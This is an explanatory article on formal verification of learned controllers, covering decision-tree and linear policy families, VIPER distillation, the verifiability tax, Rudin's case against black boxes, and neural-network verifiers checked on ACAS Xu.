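# Should safety-critical learned controllers be restricted to verifiable model families?

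## Learned controllers, formal proofs and verifiable families of models

A learned controller is a function, fitted to data or simulated experience, that maps the observed state of a system to an action. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves through trial and reward, researchers call this function a policy. Learned controllers can steer vehicles, advise pilots or run a building's heating, and some of their errors can injure people. Formal verification means proving by computation that a stated property holds for every input, or every run, in a given set. Such proofs are much easier for some kinds of model than for others, and researchers disagree about whether controllers that can injure people should be limited to the easier kinds.

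### States, actions and returns

Aircraft collision avoidance is the most common example in this field. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers built ACAS X, an internationally standardized system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and recommends a manoeuvre. For vertical manoeuvres, the state consists of the relative altitude of the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time left before they lose horizontal separation. The actions are advisories, such as descending at 1,500 feet per minute or more. A transition model gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function gives a large penalty for a collision and smaller penalties for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The engineers computed the best policy by working backwards from the moment of collision and stored the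 result as a large table of scores.

That table is optimized rather than learned. For unmanned aircraft it takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older avionics, so researchers have trained neural networks to imitate it. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a version with 45 networks that needs about 3 megabytes. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), such networks performed as well as the table in simulation. They are learned controllers, and their errors could send an aircraft towards the intruder.

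Building climate control has the same structure with lower stakes. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) runs its experiments in a simulated building, where the state is the air temperature of a zone. The controller also observes disturbances it cannot influence: outdoor temperature, humidity, wind, solar radiation and the number of occupants. Its action is a heating setpoint and a cooling setpoint, and the reward penalizes energy use and temperatures outside a comfort range.

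The return is the total reward a policy collects in one episode. Many papers, including *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The expected return, J, is the average return over starting states and chance events in the environment. Training aims to maximize J, which is also the usual measure of a finished policy's capability.

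J is a weak guide to rare failures, partly because it mixes safety with everything else in the reward. A collision-avoidance policy can raise its average return by issuing fewer needless alerts, even if it also collides slightly more often. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) found in *VESPA* that J can also be a weak guide when the reward counts only safety. They used CartPole, a benchmark in which the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The policy earns one point per step, up to 500, until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. From 53 trained tree-based policies, they picked six with an average return of at least 490 and tried to prove each one safe for 200 steps. They could not do so for any of the six, and for one the proof stopped after 27 steps.

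Another of the six failed within 200 steps from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. Those failures lower its average return by less than 0.0001 points out of 500. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of finding a failure, yet a fleet that ran ten million such episodes a day would fail roughly once a day. Real safety targets can be stricter. Katz and colleagues note that if a near mid-air collision has a probability of one in a billion per encounter, engineers must simulate billions of encounters to estimate it reliably. Sampling methods that favour dangerous encounters reduce that number, but they still produce only an estimate. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point for aviation that no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour over a complete and possibly very large input space.

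### What a proof covers

A proof covers every input in a set rather than a sample of them, but it holds only for what its author specified, which includes at least a property and the set of inputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines the basic problem in terms of a policy f, a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs Y. The policy violates the property exactly when some x in X gives an output f(x) in Y. Such an x is called a counterexample, and an engineer can replay and study it.

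This formula describes a single-decision property, which concerns only what the controller outputs at one moment. For a collision-avoidance network, Katz and colleagues give the example that it should always issue an upward advisory when both aircraft are in level flight and the intruder is below. For a building controller, An and colleagues required that the setpoint be below the zone temperature whenever the zone is too warm, and above it whenever the zone is too cold. Both checks examine only the controller, so they don't need a model of the aircraft or the building.

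A closed-loop property concerns the whole sequence of states that arises as the controller and environment act on each other, so proving one also requires a model of the environment. If f now stands for that model and π for the policy, the next state is s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(s(t))). König and colleagues call a policy safe if, from every starting state in a set S₀, the state s(t) stays inside a safe set at every step t up to a horizon n. A variant requires every run to reach a set of goal states by step n. One closed-loop property is "No two aircraft ever collide, whatever their initial positions". In 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* noted that this had not yet been proved for the 45-network controller.

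Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust to small disturbances at every step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors compound over many steps.

Verifiers also differ in which of their verdicts can be trusted. A sound verifier never calls an unsafe controller safe, but its "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm. This happens because many tools replace the exact set of reachable states with a slightly larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the controller is proven safe. If it does contain one, the real system may or may not be able to reach it. A complete verifier settles every case correctly, given enough time. Soundness matters more for a deployment decision, because wrongly calling a controller safe can kill people, while a false alarm wastes effort.

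In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a 31-node decision tree to play a simplified version of Pong, with a paddle at the bottom of the screen and walls on the other sides. The tree played perfectly in testing, but a solver found a closed-loop counterexample, a losing run in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle oscillates and may miss it. After they added one rule to the top of the tree, the solver proved that the repaired controller never loses. They could not attempt the same proof for the original Atari version because they had no model of its dynamics.

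### A worked example: the braking tree

The simplest proofs need no solver at all. Consider a controller for a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle. It observes the distance to the obstacle and its own speed. If the distance is under 12 m, it brakes; otherwise it brakes only if the speed exceeds 20 m/s. As a decision tree, this controller has three leaves:

- Leaf A: distance under 12 m. Action: brake.
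- Leaf B: distance 12 m or more, speed above 20 m/s. Action: brake.
- Leaf C: distance 12 m or more, speed 20 m/s or less. Action: do not brake.

The property to prove is "always brake when the distance is 0 to 10 m and the speed is 5 to 30 m/s". These two ranges form a box in the plane of distance and speed. Leaves B and C apply only at distances of at least 12 m, and the box ends at 10 m, so neither overlaps it. Leaf A contains the whole box and its action is to brake, so the property holds at all of the infinitely many points in the box.

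If the threshold is lowered from 12 m to 8 m, the tree no longer brakes everywhere in the box. Leaf A covers the part of the box below 8 m, and leaf B covers the part from 8 to 10 m with speeds above 20 m/s; both brake. But leaf C, which does not brake, now overlaps the box where the distance is 8 to 10 m and the speed is 5 to 20 m/s. Any point in that overlap is a counterexample. For instance, at a distance of 9 m and a speed of 10 m/s, the distance is not below 8 m and the speed is not above 20 m/s, so the tree does not brake.

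The overlap fills 12 percent of the box, so random testing would find this error almost immediately. With a threshold of 9.999 m, the overlap would fill 0.006 percent, and a short random test would probably miss the error. Checking the list of leaves finds either error with the same amount of work.

The original tree is a bad controller even though it passes its proof. Suppose the vehicle can brake at 8 m/s². From 20 m/s it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop, but at that speed the tree doesn't brake until the obstacle is less than 12 m away. The tree therefore satisfies the single-decision property but violates the closed-loop property "never hit the obstacle". The stopping-distance calculation used a model of the vehicle, which the proof did not include.

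### Families that are easy to check

A verifiable family is a class of models for which a stated kind of property can be checked with practical effort. The kind of property matters because the methods described here make properties of single decisions easy to check but provide much less assurance about closed-loop properties.

Axis-aligned decision trees are the standard example of a verifiable model family. Each test compares one variable with one threshold, so the inputs that reach a leaf form a box, and a program can check whether two boxes overlap by comparing their endpoints. The computation grows with the number of leaves times the number of variables. An and colleagues used this procedure on a climate controller for Tucson, Arizona, with 3,291 nodes, 1,646 of them leaves. They found 88 leaves that broke the rule for cold zones and corrected each by editing its setpoint. Tree ensembles,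 which combine many trees by vote or sum, lose much of this simplicity because every combination of one leaf per tree can form its own region.

In a linear model the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and a sparse linear model gives most inputs a weight of zero. Over a box, which gives each variable an interval, the output is lowest at the corner where variables with positive weights are at their lower ends and those with negative weights are at their upper ends, so evaluating the model at that corner is enough. An additive model replaces each weighted input with a curve, so that the output is b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, and the lowest output is b plus the lowest point of each curve on its own interval. If the model also contains functions of pairs of variables, and two pairs share a variable, adding up the separate minima gives a bound that may be lower than the true minimum. The check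 remains sound but may raise false alarms.

Proving a property of a linear policy can take little work. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) includes a linear policy for MountainCar, a benchmark in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The policy computes a score for pushing left, for coasting and for pushing right, and takes the action with the highest score. To prove that it pushes left whenever the car is rolling left at a speed of 0.05 or more, in the benchmark's units, one can subtract each of the other two scores from the score for pushing left. This gives two linear functions, both smallest at the leftmost position (−1.2) and the slowest speed in the range (0.05), where they equal about 2.47 and 0.40. Both values are positive, so the property holds at every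 position on the track.

A monotone model's output can only rise, or only fall, as a chosen input rises. If the model is monotone in every input, its highest and lowest outputs over a box of inputs lie at two opposite corners, however complicated the model is in between. The braking tree is monotone, since more speed never cancels braking and more distance never triggers it. If it brakes at the greatest distance and lowest speed in the box, 10 m and 5 m/s, it therefore brakes everywhere in the box. Evaluating the tree once at that point proves the property with the 12 m threshold, where it brakes, and refutes it with the 8 m threshold, where it does not. If a model is monotone in only some inputs, this shortcut works only for those inputs.

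Short programs are the least restricted of these families. A program without loops has a finite number of paths, and each path is a list of conditions followed by an action. If the conditions and the arithmetic are linear, a solver can determine whether any input in the box follows a path to a forbidden action. This method fails for loops whose length depends on the state, because nobody can list the paths in advance. A program with many branches can also have more paths than a solver can handle. Keeping programs short limits the number of paths, but verification depends mostly on the restrictions on loops and arithmetic.

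### Verifiable and interpretable are different properties

The same families appear in the literature on interpretable machine learning, and verifiability is easily confused with interpretability. A model is verifiable if a computer can check a property of it with practical effort. It is interpretable if a person can understand it, which researchers have no agreed way to measure. Kohler and colleagues use "simulatability", the ease with which a person could follow the model's computation, and distinguish working out the action for one state from reading the entire policy. Working out one action from a large tree is easy because each decision follows a single path from root to leaf, but reading the whole tree is hard. When Kohler and colleagues measured interpretability by policy size, small neural networks sometimes scored as more interpretable than trees.

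Bastani and colleagues trained a tree with 9,757 nodes to control a simulated running robot called half-cheetah. A computer can check each leaf of such a tree, as with the braking tree, and prove bounds on its outputs, but no engineer could read the tree and say what it does. The same is true of the Tucson climate controller. An algorithm found its 88 faulty leaves by checking all 1,646.

Readable models can also be hard to verify. For CartPole, Bastani and colleagues obtained a decision tree with a single test and two leaves, simple enough for anyone to memorize. Yet their proof that the pole stays up covered only the first ten time steps and relied on a linear approximation of the physics. The difficulty was in analyzing how the cart and pole move over time, which a small tree does not simplify.

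Smaller controllers tend to be easier both to verify and to understand, which is probably why people confuse the two properties. But a verifiable controller is one that a machine can check, so an argument that people must also be able to understand it needs separate support.

### The verifiability tax

Restricting the choice of model may cost performance. The verifiability tax is the expected return of the best unrestricted policy minus the expected return of the best policy obtained from the family:

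tax = J(best unrestricted policy) − J(best policy obtained from the family)

"Obtained" here means trained, altered where necessary and proved. The tax then splits into three parts. Let U be the best policy of any kind, F the best policy that the family contains, T the policy that training actually finds in the family, and V the version of T that passes the proof. Then

J(U) − J(V) = [J(U) − J(F)] + [J(F) − J(T)] + [J(T) − J(V)]

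J(U) − J(F) is the performance lost because the family cannot express better policies. J(F) − J(T) is the loss because training does not reach the best policy in the family, and J(T) − J(V) is the loss from altering the trained policy until it passes verification.

Performance lost to a limit on model size and performance lost in training have different remedies. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) compares a solver that searches for the best tree of a given depth with VIPER, a method that extracts trees from a trained network. On a small navigation task, trees of depth 3 from both methods reached a normalized return of 1.00. At depth 2, the solver's tree reached 0.06 and VIPER's reached 0.01. If the solver's tree is the best of its depth, 0.94 of VIPER's 0.99 shortfall comes from the depth limit and 0.05 from training. Better training would have gained almost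 nothing at that depth, while adding one more level of tests closed the gap.

The loss in return from altering a policy to make it provable is harder to isolate. König and colleagues repeatedly retrained tree policies on the regions where the proof had failed. On CartPole, the mean return fell from 496 to 423, but they suspect this was a side effect of their set-up, in which retraining episodes ended at step 200 while the return counted 500 steps. The verifier also ran out of memory in most runs, and no policy obtained a proof for all 200 steps, so the 73-point drop doesn't show how much return a policy would lose in reaching a full proof. On a version of MountainCar with continuous actions, 53 of 60 runs ended with a full proof, and the mean return rose from 84 to 92. Retraining for the proof can therefore raise the return when it also makes up for what the original training missed.

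Measured taxes are approximate because nobody knows the best unrestricted policy for most tasks, so researchers use the best available neural network in its place. If that network is mediocre, the measured tax will be too low and can even be negative. For half-cheetah, the network scored 4,189 and the tree 4,014, a difference of 175 points or about 4 percent. This difference includes the first two parts of the tax but not the third, since Bastani and colleagues report no safety proof for that tree. Returns on different tasks also have no common unit, so 175 points on half-cheetah and 73 on CartPole are comparable only after scaling each by the return achievable on its task.

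### Four positions

Researchers and engineers have proposed four policies for deployment. Some would deploy a safety-critical learned controller only if it belongs to a verifiable family, even if it performs worse as a result. Others would keep the neural network and prove directly that it has the required properties. A third group would leave the controller unrestricted and guard it at run time with a checked component that overrides unsafe actions, much as Christensen and colleagues pair a collision-avoidance network with a stored table that corrects its known errors. A fourth group would accept a black box without a proof if it performed well enough in testing.

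## The case for deploying only verifiable models

The case for restricting controllers to verifiable families combines two arguments that developed separately. The first, from research on interpretable machine learning, is that an explanation of an opaque model is not enough reason to trust it. The second, from formal methods, is that decision trees can control a system well and still be simple enough for a solver to check.

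### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Developers often fit a simpler model that imitates the black box and offer it as an explanation. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because if it always agreed with the black box, nobody would need the black box. If it agrees 90 percent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 percent, and a user looking at one decision may have no way of knowing whether the explanation is wrong for that decision.

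An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, can leave out the reasons altogether. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same.

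These faults might be tolerable if black boxes predicted much better than interpretable models, but Rudin argues that they usually don't when the data consist of meaningful, structured variables. In Broward County, Florida, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. Rudin concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use an interpretable model wherever one performs as well as a black box. Whether such a model exists for a given problem depends on the Rashomon set, the set of all models that perform almost as well as the best.

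### What carries over to controllers

The objection to imitations is stronger for controllers because they make many decisions in a row. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained neural policies for teams of five to seven simulated drones and fitted decision trees to them. They then checked the trees with a program that computes the probability of an event in a stochastic model. The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9 percent of decisions. At that rate, a drone's tree and network would disagree about four times in 200 steps, so a property verified for the trees may not hold for the networks.

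Farooq and Iqbal tested the networks in simulation and found that the probabilities differed from those computed for the trees by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is useful evidence, but it comes from testing rather than verification, and 0.6 points is twice the computed collision probability of 0.3 percent. By Rudin's logic, it would be better to fly the trees, because the model in control would then be the one engineers had checked, and its agreement with the networks would no longer matter.

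Rudin's argument about human understanding also supports formal verification. She wants people to examine the model that makes the decision rather than a stand-in for it, and a proof must also be about that model, even if only a computer reads the model.

Visual explanations of controllers have problems similar to those found in visual explanations of classifiers. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and unfalsifiable. It recommends using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by experiment.

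The need to investigate accidents also applies to learned controllers. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that even a very reliable self-driving car would pose a problem if its vision system failed, the car crashed and nobody could find out why. They also argue that we need not choose between an accurate but opaque robotic surgeon and a less accurate human one, because an interpretable robot could be as good as the opaque one. However, their evidence for this comes largely from image recognition and provides little support for the same claim about controlling surgical instruments.

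Other parts of the argument depend on people taking part in the decision. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1 percent of the entries in a survey with more than 130 questions, over half of the surveys will contain an error. A controller reads its inputs from sensors, so it avoids typing errors. A judge may also need to combine a risk score with facts the model lacks, but nobody has time to do that when a controller acts several times a second.

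The claim of equal performance is also weaker for controllers. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues knew of no general method for producing interpretable policies that matched deep reinforcement learning, and they called it an open problem to determine under what conditions such policies exist.

### Why a solver can check a tree

Bastani and colleagues chose decision trees partly because a tree has no fixed size, so with enough leaves it can represent a very complex policy. They also chose them because a tree divides the states into boxes and takes a single action in each. If the environment follows linear equations within regions, as in a game where a paddle must stop a ball that bounces off walls, then the tree and the environment together are linear within each of a finite number of regions. Whether the ball can get past the paddle within a given number of steps can then be written as a set of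 linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", and standard solvers can decide whether any starting state satisfies them. For neural networks, Marzari and colleagues note that checking even a single decision exactly can, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

The difficulty is finding a good tree. On CartPole, an earlier method that trained a tree policy directly reached a return of only 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 episodes. Earlier work on model compression found that networks do better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If that is right, engineers can use a network to find a good policy and then transfer it to a tree. Bastani and colleagues drew on this finding to develop VIPER, an algorithm that makes this transfer.

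### How VIPER trains a tree

VIPER starts from a trained network, the teacher, and needs two quantities from it. Q(s, a) is the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the teacher afterwards. V(s) is the total future reward from following the teacher throughout. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Run the teacher for several episodes and record every state together with the teacher's action.
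2. Draw a training set from these records, picking each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).
3. Fit a decision tree to the training set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one threshold test at a time.
4. Run the new tree for several episodes, label each state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken, and add these examples to the records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds and keep the tree that does best in validation.

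For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 episodes each.

Step 4 matters because a small error can take the student tree into a state that the teacher never visits. A tree trained only on the teacher's episodes would have no examples of how to recover. Collecting data while the student is in control provides those examples. VIPER takes this idea from an earlier algorithm, DAgger.

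The weight in step 2 is new. It is the reward from following the teacher, V, minus the reward from taking the worst available action once and then following the teacher, so it measures how much reward one wrong action could lose. Suppose that while the ball in Pong is far away, V is 10 and the worst action leads to 9.9. The weight is 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, V might still be 10 while the worst action leads to 4, which gives a weight of 6. VIPER would then pick the second state 60 times as often as the first.

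Bastani and colleagues derive the weight from an exact result. If the tree takes action a in state s, its loss there is V(s) − Q(s, a). They prove that the sum of these losses over an episode the tree controls equals, on average, the teacher's return minus the tree's return. VIPER calculates the weight using the worst action instead of the tree's action, so the weight is never less than the loss and can be computed before the tree exists.

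The version of DAgger that Bastani and colleagues used for comparison counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, so it can favour a policy that earns less reward. They illustrate this with a corridor that has a large reward behind a side exit near its left end and a slightly smaller reward at its right end. The teacher walks left and takes the exit. A policy that always moves left disagrees with the teacher in only one state on its path, the one beside the exit, but earns nothing, while a policy that always moves right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum.

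Weighting also makes the trees smaller. CART puts its tests where they remove the most errors from the training set, and after weighting, most of that set comes from states where errors lower the score substantially. In other states, the teacher's choices may follow an intricate pattern that hardly affects the score, and a tree trained without weighting needs many leaves to copy it. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score on Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21.

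| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Bastani and colleagues think this emphasis on critical states probably explains the difference. They also prove a bound on how far the student can fall short of the teacher. The bound requires a convex loss function, which decision trees do not have, so the evidence for VIPER itself is experimental.

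### What VIPER's trees achieved

On Atari Pong, the teacher worked from the screen image and scored a perfect 21. The 769-node tree used seven variables describing the ball and the paddle, and also scored 21. Bastani and colleagues had no model of the game's dynamics, so they could check only a property of single decisions. They chose robustness, which is how far all the variables can change at once without changing the action. The check took under 3 seconds for the tree at each of five random states. For a neural network, the verifier Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

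Checking the tree was between 4 and more than 1,000 times faster than checking the network, although five states are a small sample. Bastani and colleagues trained a separate network for the test because the teacher needed images as input. Tree size also affects checking time. The same check on DAgger's 7,967-node tree took 36 to 40 seconds.

The strongest result was a closed-loop proof that the repaired 31-node tree never loses a simplified game of Pong. Bastani and colleagues used a solver to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same reasoning applies after each return, so the proof covers games of any length. Each check took just under 5 seconds. Making the paddle slightly longer, without changing the tree, also removed the counterexample.

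The teacher network did not lose where the original tree did, so the fault probably arose when VIPER converted the network into a tree. Supporters of verifiable models can reply that the solver found the tree's fault and confirmed that it had been removed, while nobody knew whether the network had other faults.

On CartPole, a decision tree with a single test kept the pole up for all 200 steps in every trial, and proving it safe for ten steps took 1.5 seconds. König and colleagues later found VIPER-trained trees that pass a ten-step check but fail before step 200.

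Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove stability, meaning the system settles back into balance after a small disturbance. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, although both had earned perfect returns. They had to train another tree, using a classical controller with stability guarantees as the teacher. They then proved, for a polynomial approximation of the physics, that this tree recovers from any state within 0.03 of balance in each variable.

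On half-cheetah, the most complex task, the tree fell about 4 percent short of the network. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical reason to expect such losses. They argue that noisy data often allow many equally good models, some of them simple, but that a model imitating a fixed function usually has to give up accuracy for simplicity. VIPER imitates a fixed teacher. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues classed it among the methods for explaining black boxes, which fits when the network stays in control. When the tree replaces the network, Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations no longer applies, but the loss of accuracy from imitation remains.

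### Why some researchers reject probabilistic guarantees

VIPER made proofs easier in these small tasks, but that doesn't show that engineers should require them. König and colleagues go further, writing that "any form of probabilistic safety guarantee is insufficient" for reinforcement learning in safety-critical domains. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, similarly write that requirements for verification and accountability typically rule out neural networks. Neither paper defends its position at length, but there is a simple argument for it. In high-stakes decisions, even one error may be too many, as *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out. If the drone teams' 0.3 percent collision probability held in practice, an operator flying 1,000 missions a day would see about three collisions daily.

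Approving a controller on statistical evidence adds another chance of error. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) offer a procedure as a principled basis for deployment. It approves a policy, rejects it or abstains, with a conventional controller as the fallback. In simulations of papermaking and a chemical plant, its rate of approving unsafe policies was 4.4 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for the best alternative. Someone who requires proof would reject every policy approved this way, because the procedure cannot identify which approvals are mistaken.

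*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) takes the opposite view, calling probabilistic guarantees the most feasible approach for long tasks in realistic, uncertain environments. The disagreement arises partly because König and colleagues assume known, deterministic dynamics, whereas a real vehicle meets wind and worn tyres. Engineers can represent these as ranges, which makes the proof harder, or as probabilities, which makes the guarantee probabilistic.

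Rejecting all probabilistic guarantees goes too far, because it would exclude even a mathematical proof that, in a stated model, the chance of a collision is below one in a billion. A more defensible requirement would accept proved bounds on a probability and reject estimates from samples.

### The strong rule and the weak rule

Two rules for deployment follow from these arguments. Under the strong rule, engineers may use a safety-critical controller only after proving that it has the required safety properties. Under the weak rule, engineers should prefer a verifiable model when one performs as well as the black box, and anyone who wants to use the black box must show that no such model exists.

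The weak rule adapts a proposal by Rudin, who suggested barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A company that sold a black box would be accountable if an equally accurate transparent model existed. Rudin's milder alternative would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The version for controllers replaces interpretability with verifiability, and measures performance by return instead of accuracy.

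The next table applies both rules to VIPER's experiments, as if failure in each task could injure someone.

| Controller | Strong rule | Weak rule |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong: repaired tree, proved never to lose | Allowed | Allowed |
| Atari Pong: network, same score as the tree | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Atari Pong: tree, robustness checked at five states | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Half-cheetah: network, 4 percent better than the tree | Forbidden | Allowed if 4 percent counts as a real difference and no better tree exists |
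| Half-cheetah: tree without a safety proof | Forbidden | Allowed |

The weak rule allows unproved trees because it restricts only the model family. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) shows the risk. It reports that a compact tree matched a much larger random forest in operation but allowed an overload spike in one test scenario. The paper describes the tree as "an interpretable controller candidate, not a safety-certified system" and says that it would need hard limits on its actions and a conservative fallback.

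The weak rule forbids more when the burden of proof falls on the deployer. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues restated the proposal so that a deployer must prove that no interpretable model reaches similar accuracy, and predicted that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be deployed for high-stakes decisions. This is partly because such a proof is very hard to produce. By their account, the best methods for finding optimal decision trees could handle thousands of examples with tens of yes-or-no variables, and a deployer would have to rule out every other interpretable family as well. In 2024 Rudin and colleagues took the softer position that interpretable models should be the default for many high-stakes decisions, with exceptions that include cases where there is no practical way to build one.

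The strong rule depends on what counts as a sufficient proof. The proof for the CartPole tree covers only ten of the 200 steps in an episode. Unless the rule also specifies the property to be proved, the time horizon and the model of the environment, developers could satisfy it by proving something easy.

The strong rule also does not mention model families, so a neural network with an adequate proof is as acceptable as a tree with one. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark, 2023) demands mathematical proof of safety for advanced AI but argues that even inscrutable systems could be required to supply proofs for the actions they recommend. The strong rule leads to a restriction to trees and similar models only if engineers cannot practically prove the same properties of neural networks.

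## The case for verifying neural networks instead

Some researchers see no need to restrict controllers to trees and similar models, because engineers can already prove many properties of single decisions for small neural networks. These researchers accept that a safety-critical controller needs a proof, but they would keep the network because it is easier to train. They would either verify it as it stands or train it in a way that makes verification easier.

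### Why exact checking is hard

Most of this research concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the neuron is on and outputs the sum; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is linear, so a standard solver can quickly determine whether any input with that pattern leads to a forbidden output. The difficulty is the number of patterns, which can reach 2^300, or about 10^90, in a network with 300 neurons.

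Most of these patterns may never occur, so a method might avoid listing them all. But Marzari and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that the problem is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every network would also give a fast method for a large class of puzzles for which nobody has found one. An example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or not b or c".

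A small network can encode such a puzzle, with each variable as an input between 0 and 1. The clause "a or not b or c" fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. When every input is 0 or 1, the neuron max(0, b − a − c) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. For each variable x, two more neurons compute max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all of these terms zero, so a verifier that searches for such an input is solving the puzzle.

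NP-hardness describes the worst case, and verifiers often do much better. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Three of the seven tools solved all 100. Worst-case hardness is also a weak reason to prefer simpler-looking models, since verifying tree ensembles has been proved hard too.

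### Bounding and splitting

Verifiers avoid most of the patterns by computing bounds. Suppose a network reads a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, x, which lies between −1 and 1 m, and outputs a braking command y. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.2. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The true maximum is 1, because whenever one neuron is positive the other is zero. Interval arithmetic ignores this dependence and allows both neurons to reach 1 at once.

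Splitting the input range at x = 0 restores it. For x between 0 and 1, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. The other half gives the same bound by symmetry, so the property holds on the whole range. The choice of split matters because a split at 0.5 would allow h₁ up to 0.5 and h₂ up to 1 on the left piece, and the resulting bound of 1.5 would require another split.

A verifier can also split on a neuron such as h₁, treating its on and off cases separately. In this example that produces the same two halves as splitting the input, but in larger networks the results differ because a neuron deep in the network may switch along a complicated boundary. PyRAT, a French verifier that entered the competition, splits the inputs for small problems and the neurons for larger ReLU networks. Each split of either kind creates two new problems, so in the worst case the number of problems still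 grows exponentially.

Better bounds reduce the need to split. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ never exceeds (1 + x)/2 and h₂ never exceeds (1 − x)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels x and leaves 1, which proves the property without any split. α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier in recent competitions, similarly passes linear bounds through the layers and adjusts their slopes to tighten them. It splits where the bounds remain too loose and uses a graphics processor to handle many pieces at once. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this design.

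### ACAS Xu since 2017

Verification methods have advanced enough to check collision-avoidance networks. The best-known are the 45 networks that imitate the large table for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Each has five inputs, 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and five outputs that score the possible turn advisories. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, which extends a classical algorithm for linear inequalities to ReLU neurons, and used it to check these networks.

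They wrote ten properties, and the benchmark based on their work has 186 checks because four of the properties apply to all 45 networks. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025 the organizers allowed 116 seconds per check, and three tools settled all 186, either proving the property or finding a counterexample. On a sample of the proofs, a tool called nnenum took between 1.3 and 1.9 seconds without a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN took about 8 seconds, most of it probably start-up time.

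Bastani and colleagues used Reluplex when they measured how much faster a tree is to check than a network, so their comparison probably overstates the gap today. The tools have also reached commercial engineering software. MATLAB has included a worked example of these checks, MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, since its R2026a release.

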